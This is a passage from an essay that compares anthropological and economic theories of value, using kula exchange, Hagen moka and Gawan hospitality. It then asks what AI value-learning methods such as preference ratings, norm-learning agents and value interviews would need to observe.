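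His stronger objection concerns the Hasidic example. Robbins describes a community in which everything else serves men's study of the Torah, which in turn serves the redemption of the Jewish people. The community's three languages fit this order, with one for scripture, Yiddish for the home and English for practical affairs. Graeber granted that the analysis works on its own terms, but objected that a Hasidic man in an airport or a police cell, or talking to a camera wholesaler, is in a larger arena whose rules he did not make. The ranking holds only within a boundary that someone has drawn around the community, and Robbins leaves out the political act of drawing it.

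This is a good objection, but it does not show that the ranking is imaginary. If the man loses a large order because he will not do business on the Sabbath, his community's ranking has held in the camera market too, at a cost he could calculate. Unlike Graeber, Robbins also offers a way to describe which values take priority over others in which settings. Graeber wrote only that nobody can predict how different systems of value will fit together, and that they will never fit perfectly. An anthropologist could use Robbins's method to map the ranking, then ask, as Graeber does, who established it and who has to live by it.

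### Wholes that may not exist

Graeber's argument depends on larger wholes, although most anthropologists, Strathern among them, now doubt that societies have clear boundaries. Graeber shared this doubt and admitted that he was not entirely comfortable with Turner's constant references to totality. He responded by distinguishing wholes that an anthropologist claims to have found from wholes that people imagine. Meaning requires comparison, and comparison requires some idea of a whole, but that idea doesn't have to match anything that exists. The whole might be a society, a village or a single ceremony, and fieldworkers have to find out which.

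He also gave "society" a second meaning. For the anthropologist, it is all the actions that made it possible to impress the audience, rather than the audience itself. A Hagen woman who never spoke at a moka belongs to society in this sense, even if the men performing there forget her.

The answer works well for the Kayapo, who could describe a complete village without living in one, but less well for wages. The carpenter's pay depends on what other workers, employers and buyers do, whether or not she imagines them. If she pictured a market in which everyone wanted handmade tables, she would still earn nine hundred dollars. Step 1 of the argument therefore covers two kinds of whole, one that people imagine and one that affects them regardless of what they imagine. Kalb is right that Graeber says too little about the second.

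The same difference matters outside the market. Imagining that people on the far side of the kula ring admired him might be enough to keep a Gawan man gardening and sailing. But his fame there depended on what those people actually said, and a visitor from there who had never heard his name could tell him he was wrong.

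## Can the cases be redescribed as preferences?

An economist could accept Munn's whole account of how a Gawan man becomes famous and still call fame one of the man's preferences. He ranks fame above a full stomach, as a shopper ranks spinach above broccoli, and gives up food to get it. The economist could describe the Hagen man who wants a name and the Kayapo elder who wants people to listen to him in the same way. If so, Munn, Turner and Graeber found unusual things that people want, but not an alternative to the idea that value is a preference.

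### Other people's opinions as something to want

Economists used to take such wants for granted. The Chicago economist Gary Becker (1974) points out in *A Theory of Social Interactions* that Jeremy Bentham included a good name among his fifteen or so basic pleasures, and that Nassau Senior thought the desire for distinction might be the most powerful human passion. Later economists dropped these motives as they made the theory of demand more exact, and Becker wanted to restore them.

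In Becker's model, people produce the things they ultimately want from goods, time, skill and other people's attitudes. A carpenter who wants distinction in her trade needs other carpenters to think well of her. Becker writes their opinion as R = D + h, where D is what they would think if she made no effort and h is what she adds by working hard, giving to charity or owning a beautiful house. She divides her income between ordinary goods and reputation until another dollar would do her as much good spent on either.

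Some sociologists objected that nobody can put a price on respect. Becker replied that a price only measures what people have to give up, and people do give things up for respect. His model also addresses part of Graeber's complaint about listing prestige beside jars of spaghetti sauce, because it defines R as an attitude in other people's minds.

In *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit (2000) argue that esteem differs from ordinary goods because nobody can simply decide to admire someone. A guest can choose whether to watch his host dance, but once he watches, his opinion depends on how the dancing looks to him. He therefore cannot sell his esteem, though he can offer things that lead to it, such as attention, public praise, or his company. A man on the far side of the kula ring who recites the names of an armshell's former holders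 is giving them this kind of public praise.

Esteem also lets people enforce a standard with little effort. Social theorists had wondered why people who will not bother to keep their streets clean would bother to punish litterers. Brennan and Pettit answer that people reward and punish one another just by noticing how they behave. In The Duke Chronicle's *Brennan talks of esteem, not money* (2003), Brennan gives the example of someone leaving a restroom. She needs no applause for washing her hands because she knows others will think less of her if she doesn't wash them.

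A difficulty is that people who obviously want admiration often get less of it. Brennan and Pettit quote the philosopher Jon Elster's remark that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". They think this applies to virtues, because a kind act meant for an audience is poor evidence of how someone behaves alone. It applies much less to skills, since a pianist who shows off may still play beautifully. So a kula man could openly try to get famous shells, but obvious ambition might hurt his reputation for generosity.

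They add that people can pursue esteem without thinking about it. A host may feed his guests out of habit, and his desire for their good opinion may affect what he does only if they stop admiring him. This account of ordinary hospitality is believable, but an anthropologist could confirm it only by finding hosts who had lost their guests' esteem and seeing whether those hosts changed their behavior.

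### Generosity as a costly signal

Neither Becker nor Brennan and Pettit explain why people should admire a man for giving away food in particular. Costly signaling theory, which economists and biologists developed in the 1970s, offers a reason. According to the theory, an act that requires a large sacrifice is a believable sign of some hidden quality if people without that quality would lose too much by imitating it.

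Suppose visitors cannot tell which households garden well, but any household they believe is skilled can expect partnerships worth ten baskets of yams. Holding a feast takes six baskets' worth of effort for a skilled household and fifteen for a struggling one. The skilled household gains four baskets by holding the feast, while the struggling one would lose five. Only skilled households therefore hold feasts, and visitors are right to treat a feast as a sign of skill. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used similar reasoning to explain how employers could use diplomas to identify able workers, even if the courses taught nothing useful for the job.

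Malinowski thought that the extra work Trobriand men put into their gardens refuted the economists' picture of people who pursue their aims with the least possible effort. Graeber writes that half the harvest rotted. A signaling theorist could answer that the waste makes the gardens convincing, because a bad gardener could not waste that much. This explains more than saying that Trobrianders have a preference for prestige. It also predicts, for example, that people will give less when nobody is watching.

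But a signal can take many forms. A Gawan couple could also have shown that they were good gardeners by growing fat, although other Gawans would have thought them selfish. The theory explains why a signal has to use up resources, but an observer still has to learn from Gawans which ways of using them up they admire.

### Whether "maximizing" explains anything

Becker wrote in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* that economists assume maximizing behavior more explicitly and extensively than other social scientists do. Graeber thinks this assumption explains and predicts nothing, because a determined economist can always find something that people are maximizing. He imagines questioning someone who believes that people only ever try to maximize their gains. Asked why people give things away, this person answers that they want to maximize their prestige. Asked why some people give anonymously,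 the person answers that they want to maximize their good feelings about themselves. Graeber also thinks the assumption brings in a cynical belief that nobody acts mainly out of concern for others.

In a note, he admits that this may look like a straw man, because most accomplished economists are subtler. But his reply succeeds against anyone who adds a new want whenever the old ones fail to explain what people do. Saying that Gawans give food because they want fame explains very little if the only evidence that they want fame is that they give food.

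The reply fails against economists who specify in advance what people want. Becker does this in his treatment of charity, for example, without assuming that people are selfish. Suppose a man has $100, his friend has $20, and he wants the friend to have a quarter of their combined money. He gives $10, which leaves the friend with $30. If only the man's income rises by 10 percent, they have $130 between them. A quarter of that is $32.50, so his gift rises by 25 percent, to $12.50. If both incomes rise by 10 percent, his gift rises only to $11.

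Becker therefore expected giving to rise quickly with the giver's income, but more slowly if recipients were getting richer too, and the data could have contradicted either prediction. He cites estimates by Taussig that Americans in 1962 gave between 1.3 and 3.1 percent more for each additional 1 percent of income, depending on their income class. Schwartz, using American figures from 1929 to 1966, confirmed that giving rose less when recipients' incomes also increased.

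But these results do not show that people give to win fame. Becker mentions that people may also give to gain acclaim or avoid scorn, but sets this motive aside. One of his footnotes suggests how to tell the motives apart. Suppose that before the man decides on his gift, someone takes $5 from him and gives it to his friend. If he cares only about how much his friend has, he will cut his gift from $10 to $5, and both will have what they would have had anyway. If he also wants credit for giving, he will cut it by less. An anthropologist on Gawa could check for something similar by watching whether hosts cook less for a visitor who has already eaten. If they cook just as much, they must want something besides relieving his hunger.

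Graeber's better objection comes from a debate among anthropologists in the 1960s. The Substantivists, who followed the economist Karl Polanyi, described how different societies distribute goods. Their opponents, the Formalists, said that these descriptions did not explain why anyone took part, and that economists could study how people choose between scarce resources anywhere. Graeber thought they had a point, because without some account of motives people look like automatons following rules. But the Formalists could not explain why people wanted some things and not others. Graeber asks why most people in one place might be indifferent to chocolate cheesecake but excited by salted prune drinks.

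Becker's model has the same gap. Once we know what impresses other carpenters, it predicts how much the carpenter will spend on impressing them, but it doesn't explain why those things impress them. Becker and Murphy later tried to close the gap in a book about how people's interactions both shape and respond to their social environment. So Graeber is wrong if he means that economists cannot study social influences, but he is closer to the truth about what most of them do. Postlewaite (2010), in *Social Norms and Preferences*, reports that economists are often reluctant to include social influences if doing so means departing from their standard model.

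### A small model with three judges

A simple version of these models shows where the two views agree and where they differ. Suppose a man has ten baskets of yams. He can keep them all, or give six to visitors and eat the other four. His utility is

U = c + kE,

where c is the number of baskets he eats, E is the esteem he receives and k is how much he cares about esteem. For now, k is 1.

His exchange partner, his brother-in-law and his neighbor judge him. E is the sum of their judgments, each multiplied by how much he cares about that person's opinion. The table gives their judgments in two imaginary communities, one that admires hospitality and one that admires full storehouses.

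| | Weight | Hospitality: he gives | Hospitality: he keeps | Full stores: he gives | Full stores: he keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.5 | 10 | −4 | −6 | 4 |
| Brother-in-law | 0.3 | 8 | −2 | −4 | 5 |
| Neighbor | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Esteem (E) | | 8.4 | −2.6 | −5.2 | 4.5 |
| Baskets eaten (c) | | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Utility (U) | | 12.4 | 7.4 | −1.2 | 14.5 |

He gives the yams away where people admire hospitality, because giving them comes to 12.4 and keeping them to 7.4, but he keeps them where people admire full stores. His liking for yams and for esteem is the same in both places, and he cares about the same three people, so the only difference is in their standards.

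A change in one other person's view can change the man's decision. If only the partner in the first community comes to admire full stores, the man's utility from giving falls to 4.4 and his utility from keeping rises to 11.4, so he keeps the yams.

If k, the strength of his desire for esteem, doubles to 2, he has even more reason to give in the first community and to keep in the second, so a stronger desire for esteem would not make him more generous everywhere. To predict what he will do, an observer has to know what the people around him admire as well as how much he wants their admiration. That desire is in his head, but other people also hold the standard that makes giving admirable, and he cannot change it by wanting something else.

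Brennan and Pettit add that people judge one another by comparison. Where most owners clean up after their dogs, an owner who leaves the mess looks worse than he would elsewhere. Suppose everyone in the first community becomes generous, and the three judges therefore lower all their ratings by five. The man now gets 7.4 from giving and 2.4 from keeping. He still gives, but he is worse off than before because generosity has become ordinary.

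An economist would accept this model, since it uses a utility function and a person who chooses whatever gives him the most utility. The Gawan case can therefore be redescribed in terms of preferences. But the redescription also needs the judges' ratings, which we can't get from the man's preferences. Brennan and Pettit write in *The Economy of Esteem* that people's performance, publicity and presentation help determine how much esteem they get. To predict how much, we still need to know what their audience considers a good performance.

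### Value in several minds

The economist could reply that the ratings, such as the partner's and the neighbor's opinions, are in people's heads too. Value would then be spread over many minds but would not exist outside them.

This point is true but limited. If everyone forgot the kula, the armshells would still exist but would make nobody famous. Munn's term "intersubjective" does not require more than this.

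However, a judgment in someone's head is not necessarily a preference. A lazy neighbor can admire a generous host without wanting to be one, and might be glad to keep his own yams. His admiration resembles Kluckhohn's "desirable" more than a ranking of what he would like to do himself.

The judgments also depend on one another. Suppose each of the three judges privately thinks that lavish hospitality wastes food but believes that the other two admire it. Each praises it to avoid seeming stingy. The man hears the praise and gives his yams away. An interviewer who asked the judges only about their own tastes would conclude that nobody valued hospitality and could not explain why it continued. The explanation is still in the judges' heads, as beliefs about one another, but adding up their preferences would not reveal it.

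### How much the theory has to deny

The claim that value is not a preference may mean several things, the most modest being that social action is better evidence about value than people's separate choices. The model supports this with one qualification. If the man in the hospitable community cared only half as much about esteem, he would get 8.2 from giving and 8.7 from keeping, so he would keep his yams, just as he does where people admire full stores. A record of what he kept would look the same in both cases. An observer who also watched the judges would see that he was ignoring the community's standard in the first case and meeting it in the second.

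Social action is better evidence than isolated choices, but an observer also has to ask people what they are doing and why. The Hagen mother who put her pigs into a moka explained that she was doing it for her son, which a visitor could not have learned from seeing the pigs change hands.

A bolder claim is that shared practice determines what is valued. This is largely right about what earns recognition. A Gawan could not become famous by overeating, however much he enjoyed it or wanted others to admire it. But the claim is too strong if it means that shared practice also determines what each person thinks is worthwhile. The lobbyist considers his own job pointless despite his salary.

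The most extreme claim, that inner preferences play no part, is false. The man who cared half as much about esteem acted differently in front of the same judges, and someone who did not care at all would ignore them. Graeber did not believe the claim either. He wanted a theory of value to understand how meaning turns into desire, so he could hardly leave desire out. In his 2005 chapter, he also denied that people in his theory were simply battling over prestige.

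### Someone who rejects the local standard

Suppose that a woman in the hospitable community refuses to feed visitors, saying it is vain to court strangers for fame. She has the same ten baskets, the same judges and the same choice between giving away six baskets and keeping all ten. The model can explain her refusal in two ways.

She may care only about her neighbor's opinion. Giving is then worth 4 + 5 = 9 to her and keeping is worth 10, so she keeps the yams. Or she may care about all three judges, as the man did, but also have a conviction that adds 6 to the value of keeping. Giving is then worth 12.4 and keeping is worth 13.4, so she keeps them in this case too.

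Her choice alone does not show which explanation is right. But suppose the neighbor becomes more enthusiastic about hospitality and rates giving at 8 instead of 5. If only the neighbor matters to her, giving is now worth 12 and she changes her mind. If she is acting on conviction, giving is worth 13, which is less than 13.4, so she still refuses.

The preference view can account for such a person, because people's rankings often differ. Its weakness is that it records her conviction in the same way as a dislike of visitors. She would object because she thinks her neighbors are wrong to admire such hospitality, which is a claim about them as well as about herself.

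A strict version of the recognition view does worse. If an action has value only when others recognize it, her refusal has no value, and she is wrong about what matters because she is outnumbered. Graeber avoids this conclusion because he thinks that recognition does not create value and that people can struggle over what value is. On his account, she is proposing a different standard, and her neighbors may come to accept it. He also writes that the ultimate freedom is to decide, "collectively or individually", what makes life worth living. But if she can decide this individually, at least part of what she values does not depend on her neighbors.

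Brennan and Pettit argue that people find it hard to think well of themselves among those who think badly of them, and so have good reason to choose associates who share their values. They would therefore expect her to look for such people, which is easier in a city than on a small island. If she finds a few others who despise fame, she will have an audience again, and the action-centered theory can describe her as it describes anyone else.

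She may never find them. Graeber could say that she is acting for an imagined audience. That is plausible if she talks about people who will one day understand her, or if she would give up once she was sure nobody ever would. If she expects nobody to understand her and still refuses, the imagined audience explains no more than the good feelings that Graeber's economist attributes to every anonymous giver.

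## What an AI value learner would have to observe

The woman's refusal to feed visitors did not by itself show her reasons. People who build AI systems to learn human values face the same problem, because most of these systems learn from records of what individuals choose. If Munn, Turner and Graeber are right, these records leave out the audience for those choices.

### Choices and ratings

Programmers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's goals from behavior. A program observes someone's actions and searches for a reward function, a rule that assigns points to outcomes, under which those actions would earn a high total. If a driver always slows down near schools, for example, the program may infer a reward function that deducts points for driving fast there.

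Developers of chatbots often use reinforcement learning from human feedback instead. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a second program to give each answer a score, r, so that the chance of a rater picking answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If the scoring program gives answer A a 2 and answer B a 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 73 percent. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Some newer methods skip the scoring program but still learn from pairs of answers, and some developers replace the human raters with other AI systems.

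In this formula, the gap between two scores shows how consistently raters choose one answer over the other, not how much the difference matters to them. The gap will be large if nearly everyone slightly prefers A, and zero if raters are evenly split over something they all care about deeply.

Ratings reflect some social standards, such as politeness, but a program cannot determine from one rating whether it has learned a standard or the rater's personal taste.

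### An audit of 94 papers

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers who try to align AI with human values understand the word "values". They started from four much-cited papers and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Two team members read each of these and answered a list of questions about it.

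They found that 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 percent, while 9 percent based values on principles. Some form of utility maximization appeared in 87 percent, and 91 percent did not specify whose values were meant.

How Smart and colleagues chose papers partly explains these results. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so papers that cite them are especially likely to use preferences. The audit is therefore better evidence about this influential line of research than about all work on AI and values. It also leaves out anything from 2025 or 2026.

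Some of the answers are also more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report that their readers agreed about 85 percent of the time overall, but the fifteen figures they list average only about 70 percent. The readers agreed 85.5 percent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, so that result is fairly reliable. They agreed only 60.8 percent of the time on whether a paper located values in individuals or in groups. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.03 for this question. We therefore cannot tell from the audit how many researchers already treat values as social, which is the question that matters most to the action-centered theory.

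Smart and colleagues recommend anthropology as an alternative. They quote Graeber's definition of value, list his three senses of the word, and repeat his complaint that economics combines a very simple picture of human nature with mathematics that few outsiders can criticize. But they do not turn his definition into a method. Their question about preferences and principles does not cover it, because a diploma or a famous armshell is neither a ranking in someone's head nor an abstract ideal.

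In *Culture in the Code*, the anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that preference data miss how values emerge through social practice, so a program cannot simply extract them from behavior. One of her examples is Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where a man might bet much of his annual income, at even odds, on a clearly outmatched bird. A program that used only the betting data would infer that he was a poor judge of birds or liked losing. In Geertz's account, he was showing loyalty and saving face. A reward function could include loyalty, but the programmer would first have to know whose side the man's neighbors expected him to take.

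Schmer-Galunder also points out that the timing of an act can be part of its meaning. Mauss observed that people who receive a gift wait before returning it, and that an immediate return would turn the gift into a trade. A program that ignored the delay, or stopped recording too early, would misinterpret the exchange. Anthropologists avoid such mistakes by living with the people they study for one to three years, which Schmer-Galunder admits is an impractical model for AI.

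### What a learner could infer from one armshell

Suppose a value learner with no other data about Gawa observes a Gawan man handing a famous armshell to a visitor from Kitava. The man could have kept the armshell, so the learner records that he ranks giving it away above keeping it. He may do so because he doesn't care about the armshell, because he is fond of the visitor, or because he expects something in return. If the learner initially treats these explanations as equally likely, observing the gift does not help it choose between them, because each predicts that he will give.

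The armshell's history helps the learner, who finds out that a year earlier the man sailed to Muyuw with gifts to get it. Suppose the chance that he would go to this trouble is 10 percent if he did not care about the armshell, 30 percent if he wanted to please a friend, and 60 percent if he expected a return. The learner should now give the three explanations probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent.

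The history also shows that nearly all earlier holders passed the armshell on within a year or two, so the man could hardly have kept it. He was choosing who would get it, and may have turned down someone from another path who had courted him with food. The learner's first record described this decision poorly. The learner would also be wrong to conclude that he got nothing back, because the Kitavan may not have a good necklace for him until next year.

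The learner has to look beyond the exchange on the beach to find out about the work behind the gift. The man's wife grew much of the food he served to his partners, and other men built the canoe that took him to Muyuw. Knowing this tells the learner little about his motive, but it shows that the armshell represents many people's work, although mainly one man's name will be linked to it as it is passed on.

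The learner then has to listen to what the audience says about the man. If people in the Trobriands mention him when they show the armshell to guests, his gift has made him known there, and the learner can estimate how many people know his name, how far away they live and how long they remember it. This could take years, and it would still show only the gift's effect, not whether he gave it for that reason. To learn more about his motive, the learner could wait until one partner offered him a better necklace and another offered a path along which his name would travel farther, and see which he chose.

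The learner also could not work out what people admire just by seeing them praise this one gift. They might admire men who have held famous shells, men who give things away, or men who keep their partners' trust. The learner needs to see how people react to other men who behave differently.

| What another man does | If people admire holding shells | If people admire giving | If people admire keeping partners' trust |
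|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the armshell to the partner who expects it | Praise | Praise | Praise |
| Keeps the armshell for five years | Praise | Blame | Blame |
| Gives the armshell to someone from another path | Praise | Praise | Blame |

All three standards predict that people will praise an ordinary gift. People blame a man who keeps his armshell, which rules out the idea that they simply admire holding shells. A learner that saw only successful exchanges might never find this out, and it would also miss witchcraft.

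A man who gives his armshell to someone from another path is likely to start a dispute. His new partner will call him generous, while the men waiting on the old path will say that he cheated them. A learner that averaged these reactions would report mild indifference, which nobody felt. The learner should instead record who said what, and what each side thought a good partner owed. It should do the same when younger men disagree with their elders about how much success one man should have.

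### Learning from punishment

Several researchers have built or tested systems that observe part of this. Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, reject individual preferences as the target for AI. They want systems to have "normative competence", the ability to notice social sanctions, work out which behavior provoked them and adjust.

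In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), software agents learn from one another's punishments. In one game, sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. Each color grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the agents do best if they all plant the same one. But half of them earn double points for eating red berries and half for eating green ones. Agents can replant berries in another color and can fire a beam that temporarily freezes a nearby agent.

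Each agent uses every punishment in the game to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agent earns extra points for punishing when the classifier predicts punishment, and loses points for punishing when it does not. Agents with classifiers earned more points than agents without them, even after subtracting the points lost to punishments, and one color usually came to cover more than half of the field. In some runs that color was blue, which none of the agents liked best. A few early punishments happened to favor blue, and the agents then copied one another.

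In this game, an agent counts as approving of another whenever it could punish that agent and does not. That would be misleading on Gawa, where people did not punish a man for passing on an ordinary shell but did not talk about him either, which left him closer to obscurity than to fame.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current AI models can learn an unfamiliar norm from the people around them. A model controls a newcomer in a simplified café, shop or similar place for 200 steps. Up to nine other characters follow a hidden rule, such as queuing in an L shape, though at least one breaks it, and a red X marks anyone who does. Afterwards, the model has to complete new errands without breaking the rule. Li and colleagues made up fifty arbitrary rules so that models could not already know them.

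Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven language models, completed its errands without a violation in 55.3 percent of tests set in the place where it had learned the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0 percent, but 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the rule, so it was much better at following rules than at discovering them. Human players reached 88 percent, but this figure uses the best performance on each of 25 rules, so it probably overstates how well an ordinary person would do.

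The models learned most from breaking a rule themselves, less from seeing others punished, and hardly anything from seeing others comply. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that characters must keep away from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this rule go unpunished, but revised its belief only after it was penalized itself. A learner with this weakness would miss most of the evidence on Gawa, where people fed visitors every day without needing to be scolded. It might not learn that people minded someone holding back an armshell until it held one back itself.

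Unlike the learner in the test, a language model sent to Gawa could start from Munn's book and other written accounts. But Munn began her fieldwork in the 1970s, so the model would still have to detect what has changed since then.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used a less obvious sanction. A small language model joined two others that were discussing difficult exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed their hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with an invented word. Otherwise they replied only "No response."

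The newcomer rarely learned the norm from a record of earlier discussions. It did better when Wynn and colleagues added a program to infer the norm and edit its messages, but it then often copied the other models' individual quirks too. It kept copying quirks even when the researchers limited answers to 200 words and introduced quirks that used up space, such as opening with a sonnet. Children also copy pointless actions, but less so when copying has drawbacks.

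Li and colleagues had better results with GPT-5.6 Sol. They took eight rules it had already mastered and gave the other characters an extra habit that nobody punished. The model still succeeded every time with six of the rules, and never mistook the habit for the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol may be a stronger model, but the form of the sanction could also explain the difference. A red X appears as soon as someone breaks the rule, while a refusal to answer leaves the newcomer to guess what went wrong. Gawan sanctions were often more like the refusal, because a disappointed partner could send his next good shell to someone else.

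### Inferring a rule from restraint

A learner can sometimes discover a rule without seeing anyone punished for breaking it. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) designed a learner that assumes everyone else follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests. When another agent passes up something it would normally want, the learner becomes more confident that a rule forbids it.

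For example, suppose an agent that finds ripe apples on someone else's land would walk past them 10 percent of the time if there were no rule against taking them, and 90 percent of the time if there were. A learner that starts with 5 percent confidence in such a rule should raise this to 32 percent after seeing one agent walk past, 81 percent after two and 97 percent after three.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put their learner in a game with three experienced agents who followed five rules about picking apples, cleaning a river and paying for the cleaning. The learner considered 68 possible rules and found about five-sixths of those in force within 300 steps, while earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions. But only about a third of the rules it had accepted were real.

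This method suits the kula in one respect. A man who gives away a valuable armshell seems to act against his own interest, and if most men do the same, the learner can infer a duty to pass shells on. It could also infer duties that people follow without mentioning them.

But both this learner and the models in NormGym sort behavior by whether a rule permits or forbids it. A man who passes on an ordinary shell obeys the kula's rules as fully as one who passes on a famous armshell, though only the second is likely to be talked about on distant islands. Knowing what people permit helps a learner avoid giving offense, but Graeber defines value as the importance of actions.

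It would help to define sanctions more broadly. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo et al., 2024) defines them as words or other symbols that encourage or discourage behavior, which can include praise. Among strangers, behavior is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctions favors it. Among friends and family, the history of a particular relationship can also make behavior appropriate. Kula partners knew each other for life, and whether a man could decently hold back an armshell depended on what his partner had reason to expect. Even with this broader definition, a learner would still need a way to tell strong praise from faint praise.

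### Asking people for their reasons

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose "thick models of value". They object that preferences mix people's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to her family, but her preference ranking is the same in both cases. They also doubt that developers can solve the problem by writing instructions such as "be helpful", because the words do not settle what is helpful to a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A thick model would state what counts as a value and how values support one another, without deciding which values people should hold.

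Their main example is a study by Klingefjord and colleagues, who had a language model interview people about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with a position, such as telling her what the Bible says. The interviewer then asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. On reflection, some mentioned whether she could consult mentors with more life experience, or connect the decision with her own faith and conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues count such considerations as values if people care about them for their own sake and not only as a means.

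Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in a given situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a network, called a moral graph, to find the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This suggests that people with opposing views might accept a decision made this way, but people can find a process fair even if it has misunderstood what they value.

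These interviews capture something like Kluckhohn's "desirable", which ratings usually miss. They are less suited to tokens of value. In Munn's account, shells and fame were central to how Gawans saw the importance of what they did. But if a Gawan man said that he wanted a famous armshell, the interviewer might think he was describing a means to an end or giving in to social pressure, and set his answer aside. To avoid this, the interviewer would have to ask what the armshell meant to the people who would hear about it.

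Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical. They count Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's rule learning as an early example, so they do not rely on interviews alone. Combining the methods makes sense because each provides evidence that the others do not.

| Method | Work behind an action | Praise | Blame | Disputes over the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired ratings | Not observed | Only which answer a rater picks | Only which answer a rater rejects | Visible only as inconsistent ratings |
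| Vinitsky and colleagues | Each agent's most recent task | Inferred when nobody punishes | Observed | Merged into one prediction |
| Li and colleagues | Actions in the same place | Not observed | Observed | Absent, because there is one fixed rule |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Actions in the same place | Not observed | Not observed | Absent, because the learner assumes shared rules |
| Moral graph interviews | Not observed | Only in the reasons people give | Only in the reasons people give | Recorded as judgments about which value is wiser |

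### Hidden work

A learner that observed who receives recognition might copy a hierarchy that hides some people's work. If it watched a moka from the public ground, it would learn which men gave pigs away but might never find out who had fed the pigs.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's game shows how this could happen by accident. One of its rules required farmers to pay the cleaner in apples, but farmers had difficulty catching the cleaner to deliver them, so the learner saw few payments. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in the rule was only 40 percent, and it often inferred that farmers owed the cleaner nothing. If it had then become a farmer, it might not have paid the cleaner.

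The obvious remedy is to observe the work as well as the recognition. In Hagen gardens, a learner would see who fed the pigs. It would not learn from this whether the men exploited the women, since Josephides and Strathern agreed on the facts but disagreed about the exploitation. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their agents might settle on deeply unfair norms. They see this as an advantage for social scientists who want to model real societies, but it would be a serious fault in a system that gave people advice.

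Learning from ratings does not avoid the problem. Raters do much of the work of making a chatbot's answers acceptable, but their part is easy to overlook. Smart and colleagues found that only 29 of the 94 papers they examined gave the number of raters.

### Practice without approval

People also do many things they do not endorse. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are patterns in what people do, from injunctive norms, which people explicitly reinforce. A learner that confuses the two may infer rules that don't exist. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's game, the learner sometimes inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty. The cleaner had never let the river get that dirty, so the learner had no examples of anyone moving in those conditions.

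Watching what people praise and punish would correct this mistake, but people can reinforce a norm that none of them likes. The judges in the earlier example praised lavish hospitality only because each thought the others admired it, and Vinitsky and colleagues' agents sometimes punished one another into planting blue berries. In such cases, observing more public behavior would only make the learner more confident in the norm.

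A learner could find the disagreement by talking to people privately, as the moral graph interviewer did. It should not assume that private answers are always sincere, because people may also tell an interviewer what sounds respectable. If public praise and private opinion differ, the learner would be most useful if it reported both. It could tell the judges that most of them privately found the feasts wasteful, without revealing who had said so, and let them decide whether to keep holding the feasts.

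### Watching people and joining their audience

All this observation would be intrusive. Vinitsky and colleagues chose punishments as their data partly to protect privacy, because agents then do not have to share their rewards, which might come from personal information. But the agents still share a record of every punishment. For traffic, the researchers imagine cameras and microphones in cars that would send every honk, or decision not to honk, to a common database. A similar system in a village would record every insult and every refused gift.

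A learner may not need that much. When Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learned only from punishments they had seen for themselves, they did worse than with the full record but still better than agents without classifiers. Removing names would be less helpful, since a learner cannot tell from a record without names whose fame has spread. Some values also depend on secrecy, as with hidden heirlooms and the knowledge Trobriand chiefs keep to themselves. People can decide what to show an anthropologist and can ask her to leave, and they should have at least the same power over a value learner.

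If people know the learner is observing them, it becomes part of their audience. Suppose it gave every Gawan man a generosity score based on how many shells he had passed on, and men on other islands used the score to choose partners. Two men could raise their scores by passing ordinary shells back and forth. The score would become a new token of value, and a learner that saw everyone pursuing it might conclude that the score measured what Gawans cared about. Schmer-Galunder, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, warns that people who work toward a metric may stop asking what they care about.

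Human observers also affect the people they study. Trobrianders have read Malinowski and argued with him, and colonists changed what wampum was for by spending it. But a system that advised everyone in the kula would be an audience they all shared, whereas an anthropologist is one listener among many. Hiding the learner would reduce its effect on people's behavior but make it much more intrusive. It would be better to let it answer questions about local standards without scoring anyone. Schmer-Galunder goes further and argues that people should not treat values as targets for optimization at all. In her view, a friendship pursued for its usefulness is no longer a friendship.

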